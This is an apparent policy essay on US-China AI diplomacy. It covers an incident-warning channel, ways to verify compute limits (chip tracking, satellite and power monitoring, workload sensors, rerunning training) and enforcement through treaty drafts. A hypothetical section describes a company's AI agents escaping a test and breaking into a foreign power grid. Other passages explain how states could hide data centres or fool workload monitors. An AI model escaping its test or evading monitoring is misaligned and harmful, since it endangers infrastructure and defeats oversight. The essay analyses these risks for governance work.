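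Bessent may still be right despite China's silence, since governments leave things out of their summaries and Xi's general remark about human control is compatible with what he described. But for now the agreement rests on one minister's account. There was a similar problem after the May summit. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two readouts and found that both governments claimed to have agreed on stability but meant different things by it.

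Even a confirmed agreement might not prevent much. People were involved at every step of the false alarm over the Chinese ship, so a rule to check AI-generated intelligence before acting on it would have been more useful.

### China's international bodies and Trump's objections

China wants a broader arrangement than a bilateral channel. It published a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, likely to be based in Shanghai. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026.

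By September China had founded its international organisation, according to a foreign journalist's question at a Chinese foreign ministry briefing, reported in Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). The journalist said that China had long favoured a comprehensive approach, including ethical rules, while the United States preferred to discuss only safety and warnings between particular parties. The journalist added that the new dialogue looked more like the American approach, and asked whether China had changed its position. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel, and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States.

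Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump opposes global rules and warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. The United States has still gathered partners of its own, signing an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries shortly before the summit. *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (曾, 2026) reports that a Chinese spokeswoman, asked about the agreement, objected to closed and exclusive "small circles".

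The incident channel is probably acceptable to both leaders because it settles none of this. Trump can support it without accepting regulation, and Xi without giving up on the UN. But it leaves everyone else out. If an American company's agents broke into a hospital network in Brazil, the arrangement would give nobody a reason to alert Brazil's government. China's organisation might eventually help with such cases, but without the United States it would lack the country with most of the world's AI computing power.

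### When a company's agents break in

Suppose an American company is testing a group of AI agents, and they escape and break into the computers of a Chinese electricity company. OpenAI's agents have already escaped a test, so this isn't far-fetched. The channel would then have to work roughly as follows:

1. **The company tells its own government.** It first has to notice the escape and work out where the agents went, which could take days. Reporting rules may add more delay. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, gave developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, and 24 hours if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
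2. **An American official decides whether to warn China.** Neither government has published a threshold. Berkowitz notes that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough, or what kind of notice each side would give.
3. **The official contacts someone in China.** According to EconoTimes, public statements don't identify who would staff the channel. Bessent and He negotiated it, but a finance minister and a vice premier can't be on duty all night, and they wouldn't know how to remove an AI agent from a power company's network.
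4. **The official explains what happened.** China would need to know when the break-in began, which computers the agents reached, whether they are still active and how to lock them out. The official would also say that nobody in the US government ordered it.
5. **China responds.** It might simply repair the damage. It might also ask for the agents' records, demand that the company shut the model down, or retaliate. The two governments haven't described any procedure for this stage.

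Chinese commentators are aware of these gaps. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from the Chinese state-media account 玉渊谭天, lists what the November round should settle. The two sides would agree on what counts as a major risk and as a severe loss of control, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly and in how much detail. The commentary also calls for consequences if a side fails to report, which would go beyond a voluntary measure. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told 玉渊谭天 that there had been too little time in September to settle these details. A California state senator suggested that California could start building trust with China before the federal government does.

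The fourth step could be the hardest because, to explain how the agents got in, the United States might have to reveal a software flaw that China could then use against other targets. American officials may hesitate for hours over whether to reveal it while the agents are still inside the network.

China also has to believe the explanation. Suppose Chinese officials think there's a 30% chance that the US government ordered the attack. They expect a government to call within a day 80% of the time after a real accident, but only 20% of the time after an attack it ordered and wants to pass off as an accident. If the US calls within a day, their estimate falls to about 10%; otherwise it rises to about 63%.

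A badly run warning channel could be worse than none, because once a channel exists, the other side expects a call. If the message gets stuck in an American office, the silence looks like evidence of guilt, which it wouldn't if nobody expected a call.

The channel would also become useless if attackers learned to call as often as the innocent, because a call would then leave the officials' suspicion at 30%. An American official could still convince them by revealing information a real attacker would want to keep secret, such as the software flaw or a complete list of the computers the agents reached.

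The channel is harder to use if the Chinese power company discovers the break-in first and Chinese officials make the call. The American who answers may know nothing about it, or may know that the intruders work for an American intelligence agency. In the second case, the American has to lie or refuse to answer, and China would have little reason to trust the channel again if it caught a lie.

The United States and Russia set up a similar arrangement for cyber incidents in 2013. The Obama administration used it in October 2016 to warn Russia about interfering in the presidential election. The interference was deliberate, so an explanation of how it had happened wouldn't have solved the problem.

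### Whether this is arms control

Lonergan judged in early November that the dialogue and the channel are not arms control. They don't restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power between them, and nobody verifies or enforces them.

That seems right, and nothing announced in Shenzhen clearly changes it. Some strategists use the term more broadly. In their classic 1961 book on the subject, Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin counted any military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, which would include the Incidents at Sea agreement. But Lonergan's narrower definition is useful here because it keeps people from expecting a telephone line to slow a race.

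A government will hold back only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. An incident channel should barely affect that confidence, because it provides information about the rival's accidents but almost none about the rival's plans. It does reduce the risk that the two countries end up fighting by mistake while both are racing. That risk would be greater if they adopted deterrence by sabotage, since any accident at a data centre might then look like an attack.

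The agreement Bessent described would come closer to arms control, because it would limit what each army may do. But an outsider would find it very hard to tell whether an officer had considered a decision or just approved the AI's recommendation.

### Habits of contact and cheap promises

*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly before a crisis. Officials who have already discussed a few minor incidents together will know whom to call about a major one and what a normal answer sounds like. The regular meetings under the Incidents at Sea agreement gave American and Soviet naval officers this experience.

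Small measures can also lead to stronger ones. Under the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, European and North American states agreed to give notice of large military exercises. The notices were voluntary, and there were no inspections. In 1986 the same states agreed in Stockholm to lower the size threshold for notice and to allow inspections that the host couldn't refuse. This is the most encouraging precedent for the AI talks, although the change took 11 years and owed a lot to Mikhail Gorbachev coming to power in 1985.

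Talks are useful even to officials who don't expect them to build trust. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials value them for what they reveal about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can presumably learn similar things about the United States. This may help both governments avoid overestimating each other, as the United States overestimated the Soviet bomber fleet in the 1950s, but it also gives each a reason to send delegates who disclose very little.

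Sceptics of warning channels can find plenty of support in the record between the United States and China. China suspended several military dialogues in August 2022 after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, Nancy Pelosi, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart and China refused. American officials tend to want open lines most when relations are bad, while China has cut off contact when it is angry. If China closed a channel during a dispute over Taiwan, the two governments couldn't use it when an AI accident was most likely to look like an attack.

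Some Chinese strategists also worry that if the two navies get better at avoiding collisions, the United States will feel free to sail closer to China. AI companies might likewise take more risks if they expected their governments to settle any resulting disputes. This seems unlikely to matter much, since a company whose AI agents broke into a foreign power grid would still face lawsuits and angry regulators at home.

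A better objection is that a government gives up almost nothing by agreeing to a dialogue. One that intended to race as hard as it could would agree as readily as one that wanted to slow down, so the agreement is little evidence of either intention. In the CNBC interview, Bessent said the agreement on military AI had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. The Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to AI chips that same week.

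A government that uses a warning channel to report an accident before the other side has noticed it exposes a failure by one of its own companies, and may give away a useful software flaw. A government that only wanted to look cooperative would be reluctant to do that. One early, voluntary report of an embarrassing incident would therefore be better evidence of good faith than several more summits. There is no public record of either government making one.

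## How limits on AI development could be verified

A government that limited its own AI programme would want evidence that its rival was doing the same, which an incident channel can't provide. How hard that evidence is to get depends on what the agreement limits:

- A cap on the total number of chips is the easiest to check. A few factories make them, companies buy them in bulk, and large numbers of them need conspicuous buildings and a lot of electricity.
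- A cap on training runs limits how many operations a developer may spend on one model. A big run keeps thousands of chips working together for weeks, which an inspector inside the data centre could notice. From outside, the building looks much the same if the chips are doing inference, meaning that they run finished models for customers.
- Autonomous AI research leaves hardly any outward trace. Much of it consists of inference, and only the content of the work distinguishes an AI researcher from an AI that is fixing a bank's software.
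- A ban on releasing untested models is easy to check at the moment of release, but a company could break the spirit of it by using an untested model internally.

A developer could undermine testing by submitting a weaker model than the one it plans to release. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes ways to catch this, but warns that today's AI chips may not be secure enough to stop a well-funded state from cheating. It adds that AI capabilities are still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them, so even an honest test might miss a dangerous ability.

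Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two parts. States declare their large data centres and what they use them for. Inspectors then check that the declarations are accurate and leave out no data centre or use. A state that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest check, so if inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden data centres, it will build a hidden data centre, and the whole system is only about 30% reliable.

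| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large buildings with data-centre cooling | Small or disguised sites, and what any chip is doing | In use |
| Electricity records | Large, steady loads | Sites with their own power supply | Usable where utilities cooperate |
| Location features in chips | Chips that have moved | Chips that someone keeps offline or tampers with | Early versions exist |
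| On-site inspection | Missing chips, new cables, equipment that should be off | Undeclared sites and most software | Possible now if states allow it |
| Network monitoring | Traffic that doesn't match the declared work | Chips outside the monitored network | Small pilots |
| Rerunning past training | False accounts of how a developer made a model | Training that nobody declared | Needs development |
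| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secrets that many people know | Small, loyal teams | Possible within a year |

### Counting and locating chips

New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors, three companies make the high-speed memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and track it to a monitored data centre. If that failed, governments could stop production. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be technically sufficient today, but they do not address political questions, such as whether China would admit foreign inspectors to its chip factories.

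The chips that already exist are a bigger problem. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or to owners it can't identify. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house just 15% of the total, though it looked only for large sites.

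Timing a chip's replies to a trusted server could help to verify its location. The server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a millisecond must come from less than 150 kilometres away. The method can confirm that a chip is where its owner says it is, but a late reply might only mean that the network is slow. Nvidia described optional location software for its chips in December 2025. An owner could hide a chip by disconnecting it, so inspectors would have to treat any chip that doesn't reply as missing and search for it.

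### Finding hidden data centres

Satellite images reveal data centres mainly through their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that are unusual on such a small building. The cooling for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

A program that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in satellite pictures found every site above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that their estimate of what satellites can find is based on this one piece of open research, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

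Electricity records can narrow the search for hidden data centres, but they can't identify one alone, because aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power day and night. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mining sites. Inspectors would also need the power companies' cooperation, which a government hiding a data centre would be unlikely to encourage.

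These methods assume that nobody has tried to hide the site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100 chips at about 130 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether a state could hide that many chips under the sea. It finds this feasible but very demanding, mainly because technicians have to keep repairing the equipment during a large training run. Inspectors would also have a good chance of spotting the construction, because few factories can make the pressure vessels, and ship-tracking systems follow the ships that lay power cables.

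A mine or an ordinary-looking factory would be a more practical place to hide chips. Deliveries and staff attract little attention there, and technicians can reach the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors can't rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. The builder would also have to obtain the chips, so good records of chip sales make secret sites less likely even if nobody can find the buildings.

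### Checking what declared chips are doing

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a test of a sensor that measures the electric current going into an AI chip. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of idling, inference and training, then taught a program to recognize the permitted idling and inference. The program flagged at least 99.9% of training periods, even when Kimpson disguised the training with five tricks. In a further test, it caught all 188 episodes of training mixed in with ordinary inference, typically within three seconds.

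The weak point is the recording of permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model during it, the program learns to treat training as permitted and may never raise the alarm. Inspectors would therefore have to control what the chips run during the recording. The sensor also can't distinguish permitted inference that serves customers from permitted inference that does AI research.

Network monitoring tracks the data that chips send each other. Chips that train a model together have to exchange large updates constantly, while most inference needs much less traffic between groups of chips. Inspectors could attach devices that record the traffic and compare it with the declared work. They could also limit the speed of the connections to make large-scale training impractical. Scher and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*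 (2025) includes this option. Better methods of training over slow connections would weaken that limit. The hardware company Amodo describes two trials in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo is building its own pilot on one rack of Nvidia chips, and the startup Lucid Computing has set up a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes both its failures and its successes.

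Inspectors can check past training by rerunning parts of it. The developer saves copies of the model during training, along with the data and code used between each copy and the next. Inspectors choose some of the stretches between copies at random, repeat the training and see whether they get nearly the same result. If the developer has falsified 5% of 10,000 stretches, rerunning 60 gives a 95% chance of catching at least one, using well under 1% of the original computation. But a developer might design data and code that pass such a partial check while hiding what it really did, which Baker and colleagues list as a serious unsolved problem.

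For inference, cryptographic proofs could replace some of the rerunning. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system in which a company commits to a particular model and then proves that the model wrote a given response. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a proof takes 70 to 95 times as much computing as the response itself. Proving every response would therefore be impractical, but inspectors might ask for proofs of one in a thousand after the company had recorded them all, which would add 7% to 9.5% to the computing required. If a different model had written 1% of a million responses, the inspectors would almost certainly find out.

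These checks show that the declared work is real, but they don't rule out undeclared work, so inspectors also have to account for all the computing power. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that nearly every limit on AI research short of switching the chips off depends on this, because a company could otherwise do forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Lifland wants AI companies to report how much computing power they use for research, safety work and customers, and outside auditors to check the figures.

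Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, think that the basic version of such reports could not verify a slowdown, but that extra measures could reduce the error to about 6%. In their example, a slowdown cuts the share of computing used to make AI more capable from 66% to 20%. An error of 6% is small compared with that change, so the reports could confirm a general slowdown. But they could not rule out one large secret training run. If a company had a million H100s and could hide the use of 6% of them, those 60,000 chips could carry out 10^26 operations in about seven weeks.

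*Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) compares two approaches. Inspectors could check that chips do nothing but inference, which would support a complete pause in training, or they could check that training stays within agreed limits, which is harder but lets some of it continue. A pause is simpler to monitor, but companies would be much less willing to accept it. A pause would also need a separate rule for AI agents that do research through inference.

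### People who know

Interviews and whistleblower programs need no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart think states could put them to use in less than a year. An inspector could ask engineers separately about the same project and compare their answers, and a treaty could offer money and protection to anyone who reported a violation.

Whistleblowing works best when many people know the secret. If 500 people know about a secret project and each has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, there is a 92% chance that at least one of them will report it that year. If only 20 people know, the chance is less than 10%. Automating AI research makes cheating easier to hide because the project needs fewer people.

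The larger figure is probably too hopeful for a dictatorship. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden despite its huge staff. They all feared the same secret police, so their decisions about whether to speak weren't independent. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they stay.

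### Protecting each side's secrets

An inspector who can see everything in a data centre can also steal the trained models stored there. A model's files are worth billions of dollars and fit on a few hard drives, so no company will let a rival government copy them to check how the model was made. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares the problem to verifying something about the Coca-Cola formula.

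Inspectors could test a company's model inside a computer that neither side can secretly control. Both sides first examine the program that will run the test. The company then puts in its model, the inspectors put in their questions, and the computer reports only whether the model passed. Some AI chips have Confidential Computing features that are meant to make this possible, and the UK's AI Security Institute has tested a version with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. However, Baker and colleagues expect existing versions to be hackable, and a state with a lot at stake would try hard to hack them.

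China has another reason to distrust features in American chips, because a hidden flaw could let the designer read what the chip was doing or forge its reports. Separate devices avoid some of this risk, because both countries could examine the design, make many copies and take apart a random few. Baker and colleagues say that inspectors could add some of these devices to existing chips, although the strongest versions would need new hardware around the chips.

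The locations of data centres are less sensitive. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, even though this could help an attacker choose targets, and a list of data centres would carry the same risk. This precedent is weaker for states that practise deterrence by sabotage, because they would expect attacks on the listed sites.

### When something looks wrong

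Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If 10,000 chips each had a sensor with that error rate, inspectors would get more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore most of these, because a large training run would set off many sensors together. A state that knew this might spread its training thinly enough that the alarms it set off looked like false ones.

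Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors who remain suspicious should first ask for an explanation, then investigate, then demand more intrusive checks or a temporary shutdown of the relevant chips. If a state refuses, the refusal can itself count as a violation of the agreement. A careful investigation might take weeks, so the limits need to be strict enough that nobody could reach superintelligence in that time.

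Inspections can uncover signs of a violation without stopping it, as happened in North Korea. In 1992 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, analysed samples from the reactor site at Yongbyon. The results suggested that North Korea had extracted plutonium more often than it admitted. The inspectors asked to visit two suspected waste sites, but North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

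### How a compute limit goes out of date

Among the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the strictest would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and the most permissive would allow runs a thousand times as large. Any fixed limit will gradually become too high as algorithms improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a result that needs 10^26 operations today will need 10^26/6^*t* after *t* years.

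The table shows how many H100s a developer would need to get that result in 90 days. It assumes each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and draws a kilowatt, including cooling.

| Years from now | Operations needed | H100s needed | Power | What a satellite might show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 | 32 MW | An obvious data centre |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,400 | 5 MW | A building that is easy to overlook |
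| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 900 | 0.9 MW | Cooling like a hospital's |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 150 | 0.15 MW | One or two shipping containers |

A ban on training runs above 10^25 operations would stop covering this result after about 15 months, and a ban above 10^24 after just over two and a half years. Governments could keep up by cutting the limit to a sixth each year, but they would have to inspect more and more places. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres large enough to hold 100 H100s.

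The actual decline may be less smooth. Some improvements work only in very large runs, and a hidden developer would have to invent, copy or steal the better algorithms. But newer chips would make hiding easier, because they do more work in the same space than the H100s in the table.

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave evidence that this is already a practical problem. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in AI capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A ban on runs above 10^27 would have affected none of those. He also said that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high, so outsiders can't reliably work out the size of a run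 from how good the model is.

Kaplan still considers computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is a reason to limit total chips rather than single training runs, because researchers with fewer chips can run fewer experiments and will find better algorithms more slowly. If a cap on chips reduced the yearly gain from better algorithms from sixfold to twofold, developers would need more than six and a half years to achieve the result in the table within a 10^24 limit. Even so, Baker and colleagues doubt that states could prevent violations of any fixed limit forever. They think verification should keep the most advanced AI under oversight long enough for governments to understand it and prepare defences.

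### What nuclear inspectors had that AI inspectors lack

The closest nuclear precedent for a compute limit is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear weapons tests above 150 kilotons. American officials often suspected Soviet violations, because they estimated the size of a test from its tremors, which depended on the rock as well as the bomb. In 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site in the Joint Verification Experiment. The treaty took effect in 1990, after the two countries had agreed on better checks. Amodo, which builds verification equipment and so has a commercial interest, wants a similarly ambitious effort for AI. The history supports its view, because the two rivals did develop the measurements together, although it took them years.

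An AI limit left unchanged for 16 years, the time the Threshold Test Ban Treaty took to enter into force after it was signed in 1974, would be useless long before the end of that period. Nuclear limits last longer because the quantities they are based on change little. The treaty's limit of 150 kilotons is as large an explosion now as it was in 1974, and the IAEA has for decades treated 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one weapon.

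Enriched uranium also leaves particles on walls and equipment, so inspectors can wipe a surface and find evidence of work that ended long ago. But a chip used to train a forbidden model looks like any other once somebody has erased its memory. And a state that smuggles a trained model out of a data centre takes only a copy, so inspectors wouldn't find anything missing.

Chips have an advantage over uranium because far fewer places can produce them. Many countries mine uranium, and several have built secret enrichment plants, but nobody could build a secret factory for the best AI chips at present. Unlike plutonium, which remains dangerous for thousands of years, chips can also be switched off, and an inspector can easily check that a data centre has no power.

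Nuclear inspectors sometimes failed despite their advantages. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at sites near the buildings they had been visiting regularly. The IAEA had concentrated on declared material and lacked the authority to look much further. In 1997 it gained wider powers, but only in countries that agreed to them. An AI agreement that let inspectors visit only declared data centres would have the same weakness as the IAEA's inspections before 1991.

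### Do treaties lack verification?

*Superintelligence Strategy* is too sweeping in its objection that neither side could check whether the other was keeping to a moratorium, if the agreement includes inspections. Four months later, Baker and colleagues outlined six kinds of checks that could each provide meaningful evidence. They also said that the checks built into chips or attached to them could probably be evaded until researchers had made substantial progress.

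An agreement to shut down data centres would be the most drastic limit and the easiest to verify now. Inspectors can already confirm that a declared data centre is switched off, and Scher and colleagues would require this for any chips whose use nobody could verify. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David [in Somerville], 2026) argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that better verification tools would let operators turn them back on. Governments would be far more likely to accept an agreement that let hospitals and businesses keep using AI, but they can't yet verify that kind of agreement well.

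Work on those tools is at an early stage. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) brought together more than 100 researchers and engineers to discuss how to check AI systems without full access to them. The think tank IFP wants the United States to use its new AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, which would give the dialogue a more demanding task than exchanging warnings.

The objection also applies to Hendrycks and colleagues' own plan, because the inspections they want depend on the same unfinished tools for protecting secrets. If verification is too weak to support a treaty, states cannot rely on it to decide when to carry out sabotage.

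The more a cheat could gain, the better verification needs to be. In the worked example, state A holds back if it is at least 60% confident that B is doing the same. Suppose A starts out 50% confident, and inspectors then find no violation. If they would have caught a cheat only a third of the time, A's confidence rises to exactly 60%. But suppose secret racing by B could leave A at its mercy, so that holding back alone is worth −20 to A instead of 0. A would then need to be 92% confident, and the inspectors would have to catch a cheat about 91% of the time. Inspectors might achieve that today for a data centre with 100,000 chips, but they have little hope of doing so for a few shipping containers of chips.

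## Enforcing an agreement or building advanced AI jointly

Inspectors can report a violation, as they did in North Korea, but governments have to stop it. An AI agreement would have to make staying in worth more than cheating and deal with countries that never joined.

### Making cheating a bad bet

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state would gain 20 by secretly building superintelligence, but would gain nothing and face a penalty if the other members caught it in time. If they catch half of all cheats, the penalty has to exceed 20 to deter the state. If they catch 80%, a penalty of just over 5 is enough. If they catch only 20%, it has to exceed 80. Members with weak inspections therefore have to threaten punishments so severe that a cheat may doubt they would carry them out.

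Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes that states publicly agree to punish any violation by more than the violator gains from it. By the arithmetic above, that would work as long as inspectors catch at least half of all violations in time. But once a state has a decisive strategic advantage, nobody can punish it. Manheim suggests that the agreement would also show a future superintelligence how to remedy the violation. This helps only if the superintelligence cares about the treaty, and a state that violated the treaty would presumably try to build one that doesn't.

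The response therefore has to come while the project is unfinished. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) calls for shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which wouldn't require trust. The most direct brake would let members switch off each other's chips. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that members can't do this, and concludes that great powers would then comply mainly to protect their reputations. States value their reputations most when they expect to keep trading with each other, so this motive would do little to restrain a state that expects to dominate the others.

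Members that break an agreement can also lose benefits they already have. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricts trade in those chemicals with countries outside it. From 1990, a fund helped poorer members pay for substitutes. China and India joined soon afterwards, and eventually every country did. An AI agreement could offer members chips and access to permitted models, and withhold both from everyone else. However, under the ozone treaty countries had to replace some refrigerants and aerosols, a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a chance at superintelligence.

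*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. If this is right, fairly modest penalties might be enough to enforce an agreement, but governments would still want severe ones in reserve in case a later leader disagrees.

### The MIRI treaty draft

The most detailed proposal of this kind is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which four MIRI researchers published in November 2025. They want to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people keep using today's AI. These are its main limits:

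| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of an older model with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Allowed with approved methods, if American and Chinese inspectors on site agree |
| Training with fewer than 10^22 operations | Free |
| Keeping a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Only at a declared and monitored site |
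| Research that leads towards superintelligence or weakens verification | Banned |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations. At that rate, an unmonitored owner would need about two years to reach the 10^24 limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit below what DeepSeek used for a leading model in 2024 because they expect better algorithms to make small training runs more dangerous. They would also ban some research for the same reason.

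The United States and China would run the agreement through a council on which each has a veto. A technical body would track chips and approve training, and its director could immediately tighten the limits in an emergency. The tighter limits would lapse after 30 days unless both countries supported them.

If one country suspects another of cheating, the accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The council can then order an inspection, and the country concerned must admit inspectors within 24 hours. For a confirmed violation, the council can demand more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member may take "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on AI hardware.

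A serious weakness of the inspection rule is that the United States or China could block a surprise inspection of its own site, because both council members have to approve it. Scher and colleagues model these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it, though no country has ever requested one. The draft AI agreement partly makes up for the veto power by letting American and Chinese intelligence agencies keep doing their own checks. A veto would also look suspicious, though a government might use one to protect military secrets.

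Leaving the agreement would be difficult. A member has to give 12 months' notice and, before leaving, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it later works on superintelligence, the other members may still attack it. Scher and colleagues also mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chip clusters, but they leave these out of the main text.

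Finke recommends only four months' notice, about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. That would let members respond if an outsider suddenly started to catch up. Finke also warns that governments are more likely to break an agreement that gives them no acceptable way out. The longer period gives the remaining members more time to prepare, but a government that has decided to race is unlikely to surrender its chips first.

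Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up useful AI, end the American lead, hurt industry and risk leaking secrets. Tracking researchers and computers could also help authoritarian governments. They answer that the present race could give between one and ten people control of superintelligence, which would be far worse for freedom. This is a good answer if superintelligence is near, but if it is decades away, people would live with the monitoring for a long time and get very little in return.

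They also acknowledged in 2025 that governments weren't worried enough to sign. There has been some movement since then. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Trump said after the Shenzhen meeting that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", and the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal warned that month that AI could threaten human survival. The journal did not call for a slowdown.

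### An agreement backed by airstrikes

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* was an early and much blunter version of this plan. He wanted governments to shut down all large AI clusters, cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as algorithms improved. Governments and militaries would not be exempt. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike."

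Many readers thought he was calling for nuclear war. In a reply quoted in *Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism*, he said he hadn't suggested nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. He meant that members should destroy the data centre even if its owner had nuclear weapons. He still accepted some risk of nuclear war, as he had written in the essay, because he thought building superintelligence would kill everyone.

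A country outside the agreement has promised nothing, so it would probably see a strike as aggression. Scher and colleagues would rely first on export controls and sanctions, and they expect a coalition of the United States and China to attract nearly every other country. That seems plausible, since few countries could build frontier AI without chips from the coalition. The threat of force might deter a smaller country that tried anyway.

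Using force against the United States or China would be much harder. If China found a secret American project, the council could do nothing without American consent, so China would have to act alone. The draft asks members not to retaliate against a justified attack, but a government that thinks it is innocent is unlikely to feel bound by this. One nuclear power would then have to decide whether to sabotage another, as under MAIM. But the treaty would prohibit projects at a much earlier stage than MAIM does, so the two governments should have more time to talk before either had to make that decision.

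### Whether threats bring rivals to the table

Hendrycks and Khoja see this overlap as an argument for MAIM. They call deterrence "an organic pathway toward cooperation" because governments won't hurry to accept inspections without a strong reason. A state that fears sabotage may prefer inspections, and states that can disable a rival's project have a way to enforce an agreement.

Pressure seems to matter in negotiations. An opinion article in Townhall (2026) argues that the first American and Chinese AI talks, in 2024, produced nothing because there was no leverage. The Cold War is a stronger example. When the United States began deploying new missiles in Europe in 1983, the Soviet Union walked out of arms talks. It came back in 1985, and in 1987 the two countries agreed to destroy all their missiles of that class and to let each other's inspectors check. Gorbachev's coming to power had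 a lot to do with this, but without the new missiles the United States would have had less to trade.

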